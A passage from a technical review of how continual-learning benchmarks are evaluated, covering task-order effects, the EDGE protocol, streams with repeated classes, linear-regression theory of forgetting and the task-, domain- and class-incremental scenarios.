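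For each set of tasks, Bell and Lawrence found the orders with the smallest and largest total distance between consecutive tasks (the shortest and longest paths). The longest path caused the least forgetting, although they had expected the shortest to. With cosine distance on the striped images, the longest path had 5.6 points less forgetting than the shortest. With the curvature measure, the difference was 6.5 points on striped images, 9.8 on pairs of handwritten digits, 10.5 on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 (a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100) and 3.5 on pairs from CIFAR-100. The paper's text gives 1.1 points for CIFAR-10, but its other results for that dataset agree with 10.5.

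These differences are between two extremes. The longest path was significantly better than a random order only on the handwritten digits. The effect was also smaller on CIFAR-100, with ten tasks per sequence, than on CIFAR-10, with five. Bell and Lawrence suggest that a long path keeps the network's internal representations of successive tasks further apart, but they did not test this.

As with the time-ordered videos, the effect depends on which parts of the network are trainable. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) reports that changing which parts are trainable can change how methods rank on the same task order.

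### What three random sequences miss

Nobody can run 10^92 sequences, so Lai and colleagues used a problem small enough to run every sequence. They split six classes into three tasks of two and trained each method on all 90 sequences. The score for a sequence was the final average accuracy. They compared these 90 scores with the results an evaluator would get from three random sequences, generated with the seeds 0, 42 and 1993.

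L2P, which adapts a pretrained image network by learning small additional inputs called prompts, scored between 71.8 and 92.5 percent on six CIFAR-100 classes, depending on the sequence. On the three random sequences, it scored between 83.8 and 87.3 percent, so an evaluator who tested only those would have had no sign that accuracy could fall below 80 percent.

An average of three random scores is unbiased, but its standard error is 58 percent of the standard deviation across sequences. Lai and colleagues call the estimate biased, which is fair in one respect, because several papers they cite use the same three seeds. Those papers share the same sampling error, so it doesn't average out between them.

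The usual variance formula divides the sum of squared deviations by three, although the mean was estimated from the same three scores, so on average it gives only about two thirds of the true variance. The range is underestimated even more. If scores follow a bell curve, as Lai and colleagues found they roughly do after a mathematical transformation, three random scores span about 1.7 standard deviations on average, while all 90 span about 4.9. Three random sequences have only a 16 percent chance of including any of the five worst.

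Lai and colleagues also calculate that, with 100 classes, estimating the mean to within 10 points with 95 percent confidence would take on the order of 20,000 random sequences. This is far more than necessary, because their proof allows for a separate chance of error for every possible sequence, which isn't needed to estimate one average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, 185 sequences are enough for any scores between 0 and 100, however many possible sequences exist. Far fewer are enough when the scores vary as little as they do here. Random sequences rarely reveal the worst cases, which is a stronger reason to look beyond them.

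### EDGE and the search for extreme sequences

An extreme sequence is one on which a method does unusually well or badly. In their mathematical analysis, Lai and colleagues require the method's accuracy to be at least one standard deviation from the mean. Their protocol, EDGE, replaces three random sequences with one that should be easy, one that should be hard and one chosen at random.

EDGE finds the easy and hard sequences without training the learner or looking at any images. It passes the name of each class through the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and compares the resulting lists of numbers. "Apple" and "pear" come out as similar, for example. It then scores a whole sequence by adding up the similarities between classes in neighbouring tasks:

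S = K / [(K−1)N] × (sum of similarities between each class in a task and each class in the next task)

To build the hard sequence, the program clusters similar classes and puts them in the same task, so that different tasks have little in common. It starts with the task least similar to the others, then repeatedly adds the least similar task that remains. It repeats this with coarser and finer clusters and keeps the sequence with the lowest score. For the easy sequence, it does the reverse, spreading similar classes over different tasks. The search takes about half a second for 100 classes in ten tasks.

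The reasoning is that moving between dissimilar tasks changes the weights more, which causes more forgetting. In the 90-sequence experiments, most methods did score higher when neighbouring tasks were more similar. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy, in percent, on six CIFAR-100 classes. L2P, CODA-Prompt and RanPAC start from a pretrained network, and the other three start from scratch.

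| Method | All 90 sequences | Three random sequences | EDGE's three sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 71.8–92.5 | 83.8–87.3 | 72.8–92.0 |
| CODA-Prompt | 64.7–87.0 | 76.8–81.8 | 73.0–84.2 |
| RanPAC | 98.5–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 |
| EWC | 12.5–39.0 | 26.2–27.5 | 12.5–28.2 |
| DER | 16.8–45.5 | 24.2–34.2 | 26.4–41.3 |
| iCaRL | 36.3–53.3 | 43.0–43.0 | 38.5–43.3 |

For L2P, EDGE found sequences that scored within about a point of the best and worst possible. For EWC, which restricts changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, it found the worst sequence but missed the best score by 11 points. For DER, which adds a new feature extractor for each task, its lowest score was almost 10 points above the true minimum, and the random sequences came closer. RanPAC's best and worst scores were almost the same.

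Lai and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to each set of three scores and measured its Wasserstein distance from the true distribution. This distance is the average number of accuracy points the scores would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. On CIFAR-100, using EDGE instead of random sequences reduced the distance from 2.81 to 2.00 for L2P and from 3.89 to 1.42 for Hide-Prompt. On ImageNet-R, a harder set of images, the distance fell from 9.85 to 2.37 for CODA-Prompt but rose from 1.59 to 1.74 for L2P.

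The standard deviation of EDGE's three scores can overstate the true standard deviation. If the search worked perfectly and the scores lay 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, at the mean, and 2.5 above it, their own standard deviation would be about twice the true one. It makes more sense to treat the easy and hard scores as estimates of the two ends of the range.

In the 90-sequence test, five or six random sequences described the distribution as well as EDGE's three, and with ten to twenty sequences, random sampling and EDGE gave similar results. A few extra random runs may therefore be simpler than EDGE for an evaluator who only wants the mean and spread.

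EDGE is more useful for finding rare cases in large problems. On the CUB bird photographs, Lai and colleagues ran L2P on 600 random sequences. Six gave lower accuracy than EDGE's hard sequence (58.5 percent), and none gave higher accuracy than its easy sequence (72.3 percent). They also ran EASE, another method that uses a pretrained network, on more than 400 random sequences. Four scored below EDGE's hard sequence and one above its easy sequence, but the whole range was only 84.1 to 85.4 percent. The search can also fail on large problems. For FOSTER on the full CIFAR-100, three random sequences covered a slightly wider range than EDGE's three.

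The idea behind EDGE seems to conflict with Bell and Lawrence's results, in which the longest path between tasks caused the least forgetting, but the experiments differ. EDGE changes which classes share a task as well as the order of the tasks, and it measures similarity by comparing class names. Bell and Lawrence kept the tasks fixed and compared them using their defining numbers or the curvature of the error. Their tasks also shared a single yes-or-no output, so the same answer meant something different in each task. Neither result supports a general rule that similar neighbouring tasks make a sequence easy, so an evaluator who uses similarity to pick the hard sequence should compare it with some random ones.

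### Does the worst order matter to someone who meets only one?

A household robot learns its classes in only one order, so the range of results across orders measures the risk to its owner. If real orders resembled the 600 random ones, about one L2P user in a hundred would get a worse result than the result on EDGE's hard sequence. A single owner might accept that chance, but a manufacturer with 100,000 robots would have about 1,000 unhappy customers, and a hospital might not accept the risk at all.

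Real tasks do not arrive in random order. A shop may add all its fruit in one month and all its tools in the next, so that similar classes arrive together, as they do in EDGE's hard sequence. That sequence could be closer to normal for the shop than a random one. In other cases, which Bell and Lawrence had in mind, the designer controls the order and can avoid bad ones.

An evaluator can make these assumptions explicit. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, propose giving each order o a weight q(o), with the weights adding up to 1, and defining a method's score as

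score = sum over all orders of q(o) × expected result on order o

Weighting every task order equally gives the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the worst order gives a worst-case test. A user who knows in advance which order the tasks will come in can put all the weight on that order.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of task order on software that predicts where nearby road users will go. The four tasks were urban merging, highway merging, intersections and roundabouts. They ran four learning methods through all 24 orders three times each, 288 runs in all. Order accounted for 65 to 91 percent of the variation in measures of backward transfer and of the error on each task just after learning it. The choice of first task accounted for 90 to 99 percent of this effect.

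The cause was urban merging, which had only 5,378 training records, while the other tasks had between about 51,000 and 134,000. When it came first, the predicted position was still off by 21.5 metres on average after training on it. When another task came first, the error on that task was between 1.0 and 2.8 metres. By the end of the sequence, the average error on urban merging was between 0.96 and 1.18 metres wherever it had appeared. Its place in the sequence would therefore matter mainly to someone who relied on the system from the start, before it had learned all four tasks.

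Li and colleagues' repeated runs also show that chance is easily mistaken for an effect of order. When they ranked the four methods by error just after learning, two orders that differed only in their last two tasks gave exactly opposite rankings. They traced this to the first task, which was the same in both orders, so the reversal came mainly from random differences between training runs. On measures based on error just after learning, the best method was clearly ahead of the second best in only 2 to 11 of the 24 orders, compared with 16 or 17 when they used the error at the end of the sequence. A worst case found by running each order once may therefore be partly bad luck, and it is worth repeating the run before rejecting a method because of it.

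### Streams in which classes return

In the streams described so far, each class appears only once. *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (Hemati, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) presents two programs that generate streams in which classes recur. The environment controls what returns and when, whereas in replay the learner does.

The slot-based generator divides the stream into N tasks, each with K slots, and fills each slot with examples of one class. It uses every example in the dataset exactly once, so classes can recur without any image being repeated. With ten digits and five tasks, two slots per task put each digit in only one task, ten slots put every digit in every task, and values in between give partial repetition. Because the data stay the same, changing K is a fairly clean way to test how spreading a class across tasks affects learning.

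The sampling-based generator can make streams of any length and can show the same image more than once. It has four settings:

- the stream length, which is the number of tasks
- the number of examples in each task
- the first-occurrence distribution, which sets how likely a class is to make its first appearance at each point in the stream
- the repetition probability, which is the chance that a class appears in any given task after its first appearance

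The program first draws a table with a row for each class and a column for each task. It uses the first-occurrence distribution to mark the task where each class first appears, then marks later appearances at random according to the repetition probability. It then fills each task with an equal number of examples from each marked class.

*Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used this generator with CIFAR-100. Each stream had 50 tasks of 2,000 images. A class that first appears in task 10 has 40 later chances to return, so its expected number of appearances is 1 + 40p, where p is its repetition probability.

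| Repetition probability | Expected appearances in 50 tasks | Average wait for the next appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | never returns |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 tasks |
| 0.2 | 9 | 5 tasks |
| 0.5 | 21 | 2 tasks |
| 1 | 41 | 1 task |

When the probability that a class recurs is 0, the stream is the standard test, in which each class belongs to a single task. When it is 1, every class that has appeared once is present in every later task, and the mixture changes only when new classes arrive. If all the classes also start in the first task, every task contains all of them and the stream is close to an ordinary shuffled one.

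When the task size is fixed, raising the probability that a class appears in a task also reduces the number of images of it in each task. A task of 2,000 images has 400 images per class if five classes are present, but only 20 per class if all 100 are.

### How repetition changes the ranking, and the value of replay

The competition allowed participants to store up to 200 internal representations but no raw images. The organizers also tested the finalists and several standard methods on a CIFAR-100 stream without repetition, which had 20 tasks of five classes each. The table gives the percent accuracy on all 100 classes at the end of training. The results with repetition are averages over three streams.

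| Method | With repetition | Without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| HAT-CIR | 62.75 | 24.30 |
| Horde | 41.11 | 3.39 |
| DWGRNet | 40.91 | 7.59 |
| Replay with 2,000 stored images | 21.91 | 25.35 |
| Replay with 200 stored images | 9.87 | 3.74 |
| No protection against forgetting | 7.83 | 1.67 |

Replay with 2,000 images scored well below all three finalist methods when classes recurred, but slightly above them when each class appeared in only one task. The finalist methods all train separate networks, or parts of networks, on different tasks and combine their outputs. HAT-CIR, the winner, scores each class using the three most recent tasks in which it appeared. If a class appears only once, HAT-CIR has to rely on a single task's network, which was never trained to distinguish that class from most of the others. Hemati and colleagues' competition report suggests that repetition helps these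 methods because each class appears alongside different classes each time. But the two kinds of stream also differ in the number and size of their tasks, and the finalist methods were designed for streams with repetition, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2025), in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, compared 12 methods that store no old images, including two new versions of Horde. In their standard stream, the learner starts with 50 classes and then gets ten tasks of five new classes each. In the version with repetition, it starts with half the images of 50 classes and then gets 99 small tasks. Each of the 100 classes has a 15 percent chance of appearing in each small task. They averaged accuracy over the whole sequence.

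PRAKA ranked first without repetition, at 63.1 percent, but seventh with it, at 43.1 percent. PASS fell from fourth, at 62.1 percent, to tenth, at 30.2 percent. MAS, an older method that restricts changes to important weights, rose from joint tenth, at 45.9 percent, to third, at 49.3 percent. Even plain training, with no protection against forgetting, improved from 14.2 to 36.2 percent. The Horde versions tied for second without repetition and took the first two places with it.

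PRAKA and PASS keep a summary of each class's features to stand in for its missing images. Tscheschner and colleagues suspect that these summaries are poor when a small task shows only part of a class, and that later training passes the errors on. The hyperparameters may also have contributed, because the researchers took them from the standard stream for all the existing methods and reused them for repetition. MAS and similar methods showed gains only when a task could not change the output weights of classes absent from it.

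The number of classes a method learns from at the start also matters. Horde scored 62.9 percent without repetition in this study, compared with 3.39 percent in the competition's test. This study used revised versions of the methods and averaged accuracy over the sequence, but it also gave them 50 classes at the start instead of five.

On average, repetition reduces the advantage of replay. Hemati and colleagues' 2023 study followed a network through 500 tasks with a repetition probability of 0.2. Replay led plain training by about 25 points after 100 tasks and by 7 points after 500. At first, the plainly trained network's accuracy on a class dropped to zero as soon as a task omitted that class, but the network retained more over time. In the slot-based streams, replay's lead also shrank as repetition increased. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, Learning without Forgetting eventually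 overtook replay. This method stores no images and trains the network to preserve its earlier outputs.

Replay can still help with rare classes even when it doesn't improve overall accuracy. Hemati and colleagues made CIFAR-100 streams in which 90 percent of the classes returned in every task and the rest had a repetition probability of 0.1. Overall accuracy at the end was 58.0 percent for training without replay and 57.7 percent for replay with reservoir sampling. But on the classes absent from the last task, all of them rare, training without replay scored 5.0 percent and replay 11.4. A buffer that reserved more space for rare classes raised accuracy on these classes to 52.2 percent, while overall accuracy rose only to 60.8. When half the classes were rare, overall accuracy with this buffer was 13.4 points higher than without replay, compared with 2.8 points when a tenth were rare.

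Milder differences in frequency may matter much less. Tscheschner and colleagues also tried a stream in which the repetition probability varied by class and averaged about 15 percent. No method's average accuracy changed by more than three points.

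## What mathematics says about task order

Experiments on task order have given conflicting results about whether consecutive tasks should be similar, and deep networks are too complicated to calculate the answer in advance. Theorists have therefore studied linear regression, where they can calculate the effect of each task exactly.

### Learning as projection

A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analysed such a model under three assumptions. First, many settings of the weights fit each task perfectly. Second, at least one setting, w*, fits all the tasks at once (joint realizability). Third, the model trains on each task to convergence, without access to earlier data or protection against forgetting.

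Training then moves the weights to the nearest setting that fits the current task. In symbols,

w(t) − w* = P(t) × [w(t−1) − w*]

Here w(t) is the list of weights after task t, so the left side is the error that remains in the weights. P(t) is a projection that removes the part of the error that shows up in task t's data and leaves the rest unchanged. The total error in the weights therefore never grows, but forgetting is still possible, because removing one part of the error can make the rest show up in an earlier task's data.

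### Two tasks in two orders

In one example, a model has two weights, w1 and w2, whose true values are 1 and 0. Task A's data require w1 = 1, and task B's data require w1 + w2 = 1. Both weights start at zero.

If the model learns A first, it moves to the nearest point with w1 = 1, which is (1, 0). That point already satisfies B, so the model ends with no error on either task. If it learns B first, it moves to (0.5, 0.5), the nearest point where the weights add up to 1. Learning A then raises w1 to 1 and leaves w2 unchanged, giving (1, 0.5). The model now gets A right, but its weights add up to 1.5, so it has partly forgotten B.

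Each task constrains the weights along one direction, and these two directions are 45 degrees apart. If both directions have length 1, the squared error on B is 0.125. For any angle θ, with the true weights one unit along A's direction, the order B then A leaves

squared error on B = cos²θ × sin⁴θ

Learning B leaves an error of length sin θ in the weights, and learning A then shrinks it to sin θ × cos θ. The component of the remaining error along B's direction is sin θ times its length, so the error on B is sin²θ × cos θ. Squaring this gives the formula.

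The same learner can thus forget nothing or a substantial amount on the same two tasks, depending only on their order. The error is zero when the angle between the tasks is 0 degrees, where they are identical, or 90 degrees, where learning one does not affect the other. It is largest, at 0.148, at about 55 degrees.

Starting with A is better because only A's data determine the true weights completely. Similarity alone cannot show this, because the angle between A and B is the same in either order. A symmetric measure, such as EDGE's comparison of class names, would give both orders the same score.

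Evron and colleagues also worked out the worst case over all true weights of length 1 or less. After one pass through the two tasks, the squared error on the first task can be as high as cos²θ × sin²θ. Each further pass multiplies this maximum by cos⁴θ.

| Angle between tasks | Example above, B then A | Worst case, one pass | Worst case, ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
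| 15° | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.018 |
| 30° | 0.047 | 0.188 | 0.001 |
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.250 | under 0.001 |
| 60° | 0.141 | 0.188 | under 0.001 |
| 75° | 0.058 | 0.063 | under 0.001 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moderately similar tasks cause the most forgetting after one pass. After ten passes, the most harmful angle between tasks is only about 13 degrees, because training on nearly identical tasks corrects very little of the error each time they return. Whether similar tasks cause more or less forgetting therefore depends on how often they recur.

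### Many small changes

Longer sequences can be much worse. In a model with two weights, the settings that fit a task form a line, and learning the task projects the error in the weights onto that line. Suppose each new task turns the line by 0.9 degrees, so that 100 further tasks turn it through a right angle. Each projection shortens the error by only about 0.01 percent. After the last task, the error still has 98.8 percent of its original length and is at right angles to the first task's line, so the squared error on the first task is 0.98 out of a possible 1. Going straight from the first task to the last would have left no error.

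Evron and colleagues used a similar construction, with most tasks bunched near the first, to prove that average forgetting can get arbitrarily close to the maximum when each task appears once. An evaluator looking for a hard stream could therefore try one that changes gradually.

### Alternating tasks, and leaving typical ones until last

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, gave each task its own true weights, and used the squared distance D between two tasks' weights to measure how different the tasks are. They assumed that every task has n examples with equally noisy labels, that the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve, and that the model has p weights, with p at least n + 2. If all the tasks' true weights also have the same length, the order of T tasks affects average forgetting only through the term

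[1/(T−1)] × sum over positions i < j of c(i,j) × D(i,j)

where c(i,j) = (1−r) × [r^(T−i) − r^(j−i) + r^(T−j)] and r = 1 − n/p.

The coefficient c(i,j) measures how much a difference between the tasks in positions i and j adds to forgetting. It tends to be smallest for neighbouring tasks near the start. With four tasks and half as many examples as weights, c(3,4) is 0.5 and c(1,2) is −0.06, so making the first two tasks less alike reduces forgetting. For four tasks, c(1,2) is negative only if the model is small enough that the number of examples is more than about 38 percent of the number of weights.

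Suppose two of the four tasks are of kind A and two are of kind B. With the same settings, the term is 0.354 × D for the order ABAB, 0.375 × D for ABBA and 0.438 × D for AABB. Lin and colleagues proved that strict alternation causes the least forgetting for four or six tasks split equally between two kinds. In experiments with four tasks, alternation also caused the least forgetting in small networks trained on handwritten digits.

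The best order also depends on the measure. Lin and colleagues considered sequences in which all tasks but one are identical. They showed that forgetting is lowest when the odd task comes somewhere between second place and the middle of the sequence, while the final error over all tasks is lowest when it comes first.

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, assumed that a few hidden factors generate both the inputs and the correct outputs of every task, with many more inputs than factors. They started from tasks that are all equally similar, with correlation m, and calculated the effect of small departures from this. The effect of order splits into two factors:

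- Where a pair of tasks falls in the sequence. Early pairs should differ and late pairs should be alike, which suggests learning the least typical tasks first and the most typical last.
- How far apart the two tasks are in the sequence. Neighbours should differ, and similar tasks should be far apart.

Both rules hold only under certain conditions. In simulations, putting typical tasks last beat a random order when the average correlation was large, but not when it was small. The rule about neighbours holds only if there are enough tasks for a given correlation. With seven tasks, the coefficient that governs it is −0.31 at a correlation of 0.2 but +0.10 at 0.1, and the positive sign reverses the advice. Both rules also improved performance when Li and Hiratani tested them on image classification with two kinds of network. They estimated similarity by measuring how well a network trained on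 one task did on another without further training, which required data from every task in advance.

### A greedy order that fails

In the projection model, Pythagoras' theorem gives a simple argument for placing dissimilar tasks next to each other. Each time the model learns a task, its squared distance from w* falls by the square of the distance it moves. A greedy order therefore always picks the remaining task that requires the largest move. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) studied this rule in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, under the same three assumptions as Evron and colleagues. They also studied a version that needs less computation, which picks the task with the largest current loss.

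Both versions beat random orders on 50 artificial regression tasks and on 50 two-way classification tasks made from CIFAR-100. The classification test stayed close to the linear model, since only the output layer was trainable and the network beneath it had already learned CIFAR-100.

Tsipory and colleagues proved that if each task leaves only one direction of the weights undetermined, the greedy order brings the average loss below 1/(eT) after T tasks, where e ≈ 2.72 and the loss is scaled so that an untrained model's is at most 1. Without that restriction, the greedy order can fail badly. For any number of weights d ≥ 30, they constructed d − 1 tasks on which a single greedy pass ends with an average loss of at least 1/8 − 1/(4d), so the loss does not approach zero as weights and tasks are added.

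Allowing the greedy rule to repeat tasks removes the problem. The loss after k steps then falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the cube root of k. Another remedy is to start with the greedy order and switch to a random one once the moves become small. In experiments, this hybrid did better than a random order but worse than a purely greedy one.

### Current bounds for random orders

Random orders matter to evaluators because benchmarks that split a dataset into random groups of classes produce them automatically, as *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) points out. In the linear model, these orders are safe on average. The basic reason is again Pythagoras' theorem. The loss on a new task, measured as the squared distance to its solutions, equals the drop in squared distance from w* when the model learns it. These drops cannot add up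 to more than the initial squared distance. If that squared distance is 1, the expected losses over k random tasks average at most 1/k.

Users get the final model, however, and its loss could be higher than the average along the way. Theorists took several years to rule out a large gap:

| Work | Bound after k random tasks | Can tasks repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, 2022 | 9(d − r)/k, where r is the average number of directions a task fixes | Yes |
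| *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) | order of 1/k^(1/4), whatever the number of weights | Yes, with a separate bound for no repeats |
| Attia and colleagues, 2025, as cited by Tsipory and colleagues | 13/√k | Either |
| Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* | 3/(k+1) | Yes |

*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* showed that presenting tasks in random order is enough to make the loss vanish over a long sequence, even if no task is repeated. Dereziński and Dong's result concerns the Kaczmarz method, a 1937 procedure that solves a system of equations one equation at a time and follows the same steps as the regression model. Google's Gemini linked the problem to another branch of mathematics, and OpenAI's ChatGPT then found the proof.

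In the proof, removing any one of k + 1 independent random tasks leaves a sequence with the same distribution as k random tasks. The loss after k tasks therefore equals the average effect of leaving one task out. ChatGPT proved that these effects sum to at most 3, so their average is at most 3/(k+1).

Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, found a simpler argument and derived a bound on forgetting itself:

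expected forgetting ≤ 10 × R² × ‖w*‖² / k

R bounds the scale of the data, ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weights, and forgetting is half the squared error, averaged over the tasks seen. No learning method can guarantee a rate faster than 1/k, so only the constant can be improved.

For 999 tasks with 1,000 weights, the greedy order's loss can be 0.125 or more, while 999 random draws from any such collection have an expected loss of at most 0.003. The comparison is less clear if random orders, like the greedy order, cannot repeat a task. The 13/√k bound is then 0.41, and it drops below 0.125 only after about 10,800 tasks.

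Fixed cycles, such as morning, noon and night, also avoid permanent forgetting, but the guarantee is weaker. For T tasks in a repeating cycle, Evron and colleagues proved that forgetting is at most T²/√k after training on k tasks, counting repeats. With ten tasks, this limit falls below 1 only after 1,000 full cycles, although a second bound is tighter for models with few weights.

### Agreement and conflict with experiments

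Several experimental results fit the theory. Evron and colleagues cite a study of deep networks in which forgetting was small when two tasks were very similar or very different. In Hemati and colleagues' 500-task streams, an unprotected network kept more of what it had learned as classes continued to return, much as the linear model does. Bell and Lawrence's finding about long paths agrees with the advice to put dissimilar tasks next to each other.

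The theorems cover changes only in the order of fixed tasks, so they do not apply directly to EDGE, which also regroups the classes. Tsipory and colleagues make the same point about other studies that favoured similar neighbouring tasks. Those studies put more varied classes into each task, which may have made the tasks easier to build on.

In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) report a directly conflicting result for learners that see each example once and do not train to convergence. They trained small networks on six tasks, two of which had the same classes but different images. Placing these two tasks next to each other, rather than moving the second to the end, gave slightly higher final accuracy on both CIFAR-100 (23.6 versus 21.7 percent) and handwritten digits with rearranged pixels (75.4 versus 73.6 percent).

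The mathematics in the same paper can support either choice, depending on q, the factor by which Cao and colleagues' bound multiplies old errors at each new task. The bound favours keeping similar tasks apart if q is below 1 and putting them together if q is above 1. But q includes a factor of 4 that comes from the method of proof, not from the learner, so a real network's behaviour wouldn't necessarily change at q = 1.

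Other theories give different advice because they model different learners or goals. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) analyzes a learner that replays all its old data and finds that the tasks with the strongest signal should come first. Tsipory and colleagues note that a system that must perform well on each new task before training on it may do better when consecutive tasks are similar, even if dissimilar ones would give a better final average.

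### From a theorem to a score

Evaluators cannot yet use these results to predict a deep network's score on a particular sequence, because the bounds are too loose at the lengths of ordinary benchmarks. With ten tasks, Schliserman and Koren's bound on forgetting is twice the largest loss that a model with all its weights at zero could have. The bound falls below that loss only after 20 tasks.

The exact formulas require quantities that nobody knows for a deep network, such as the distance between two tasks' true weights. Their assumptions also exclude effects that matter in practice. Lin and colleagues give every task the same number of examples, but in Li and colleagues' driving experiments, most of the effect of order came from one task with very little data. The assumption of joint realizability excludes tasks that require different answers to the same input, as can happen when several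 tasks share one yes-or-no output.

A deep network also changes its internal features as it learns, while a linear model's inputs stay fixed. In Hayes and Kanan's experiments, the instance-ordered stream did far more harm when every layer was trainable than when only the output layer was, which suggests that this difference can matter a lot.

Even a correct prediction of the loss would not determine the accuracy. In the two-weight example, the model's prediction for task B is off by 0.354. If the task were only to classify values as above or below a threshold, that error might change every answer or none, depending on how close the correct values were to the threshold.

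## Experiments that hold the data fixed and change the rules of the test

Changing one rule of the test can change a method's score by tens of percentage points, even when the images, the tasks and their order stay the same. These rules set what information the learner has when it answers, when the tests take place, how the designer chooses the settings, how much the learner may store, and which of its layers may change.

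### Whether the learner knows the task

Split MNIST, a common small test, divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The network learns the pairs one after another. Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias distinguished three scenarios, which differ in what the network knows at test time and what it has to answer:

- Task-incremental: the tester names the pair that a digit comes from, and the network chooses between two answers.
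- Domain-incremental: the tester doesn't name the pair, and the network answers only whether the digit is the first or second of its pair. With these pairs, that amounts to telling even digits from odd ones.
- Class-incremental: the tester gives no hint, and the network has to pick the right digit out of all ten.

Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) independently arrived at a similar scheme in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* and ran the same kind of small network through all three scenarios. The table shows the average percent accuracy over the five tasks at the end of training. The figures for LwF (Learning without Forgetting) and DGR, which trains a second network to generate imitations of old digits, come from van de Ven and Tolias, who used the same network and training procedure.

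| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| EWC | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.0 | 24.2 |
| Replay, 1,100 stored images | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| DGR | 99.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 |
| Offline baseline | 99.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 |

EWC looks nearly perfect in the task-incremental test but useless in the class-incremental one. It scored just under 20 percent in the class-incremental test, which is what a network would score if it recognized only 8 and 9. In the domain-incremental test, a network that classified the last pair correctly and guessed on the rest would average about 60 percent, slightly more than EWC did. Yet the network trained with EWC has kept some of what it learned earlier, because it can still tell a 0 from a 1 when those are the only two options.

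Farquhar and Gal (2018) explain the gap with an example in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*. After four tasks, a network shown a 1 may classify it as a 7 because it trained on 7s more recently. If the tester allows only 0 and 1 as answers, the same network gets it right. Farquhar and Gal tested this by training networks under class-incremental rules, then blocking every answer outside the correct pair at test time only. Without the blocking, EWC and a related method, VCL, were right only on the latest pair, but with it they did about as well as methods that replay old data. The training was the same, so restricting the answers at test time accounts for the difference.

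They also found that VCL did well on old digits only because it used an optional set of 40 stored images per task. Without those images, it forgot the old tasks completely.

Farquhar and Gal conclude that task-incremental tests make methods such as EWC look better than they are. They add that a designer who can identify the task could usually train a separate classifier for each one, which would generally work better. A task-incremental score should therefore be compared with the scores of separate classifiers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, still see a use for the scenario because when the task is known, the main challenge becomes transferring knowledge between tasks instead of preventing forgetting.

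Farquhar and Gal propose five requirements for a test. Later tasks should resemble earlier ones, all tasks should share the same outputs, the tester should not tell the learner which task it faces, the learner should not retrain freely on old tasks, and there should be more than two tasks. Permuted MNIST, another popular test, breaks the first requirement. Each of its tasks scrambles the pixels of every digit in a new fixed pattern, as if someone rewired all of a Mars rover's sensors whenever it reached new ground. A network's predictions on such images are uncertain, whereas real new situations resemble old ones closely enough to cause confident mistakes.

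The five requirements did not matter equally in the experiments. Telling the networks which task they faced hid the weakness of EWC and VCL, but letting the networks cycle through the tasks several times did not. Replacing the digits with harder pictures of clothing lowered some scores without changing the ranking of the methods, so changing the rules revealed more about the methods than changing the dataset did.

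Much of the class-incremental loss comes from the output layer, which is biased towards recent classes. In *Is Continual Learning Truly Learning Representations Continually?*, Cha, Shim and colleagues (2022) retrained only that layer, with 20 images per class, to measure what the rest of the network had kept. On a sequence of 100 ImageNet classes, plain training and MAS scored below SS-IL, a method that counters this bias. After their output layers were retrained, both scored above SS-IL. Inamdar and colleagues' tests after five examples gave a similar result. But a user who has no labelled examples of old classes still gets the biased answers, so the ordinary class-incremental score is a better guide to the system's performance for that user.

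### Simple methods as a check

Comparing a published method with something simpler shows how much the method adds. Hsu and colleagues first varied the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes of the weights. In the task-incremental test, plain training scored 93.5 percent with the Adam optimizer and 98.1 percent with Adagrad, an older one. EWC scored 97.7 percent with Adam, so it seems to add about four points over the first baseline and nothing over the second.

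Hsu and colleagues also gave replay as much memory as online EWC and SI, two methods related to EWC that store extra numbers about each weight. In this network, those numbers total about 1.14 million and take up the same space as 1,100 images. With that many images, replay scored 90.8 percent in the class-incremental test, while online EWC and SI scored under 20 percent. When they stored each pixel in one byte instead of four, the buffer held 4,400 images and replay reached 95.6 percent. This beat the best of the more elaborate replay methods, which scored 92.6 percent, although methods that store images could presumably use the same compression.

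GDumb, a more extreme check, keeps a sample of the stream with equal numbers of images from each class and, before each test, trains a new network from scratch on that sample alone. A method that scores lower than GDumb with the same buffer has therefore gained nothing from training on the rest of the stream. Cha and colleagues report that GDumb beat existing methods in most of the settings where its designers tried it. However, it depends on a varied sample, which may be why it did poorly on Banerjee and colleagues' class-instance stream.

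### What tests at the ends of tasks miss

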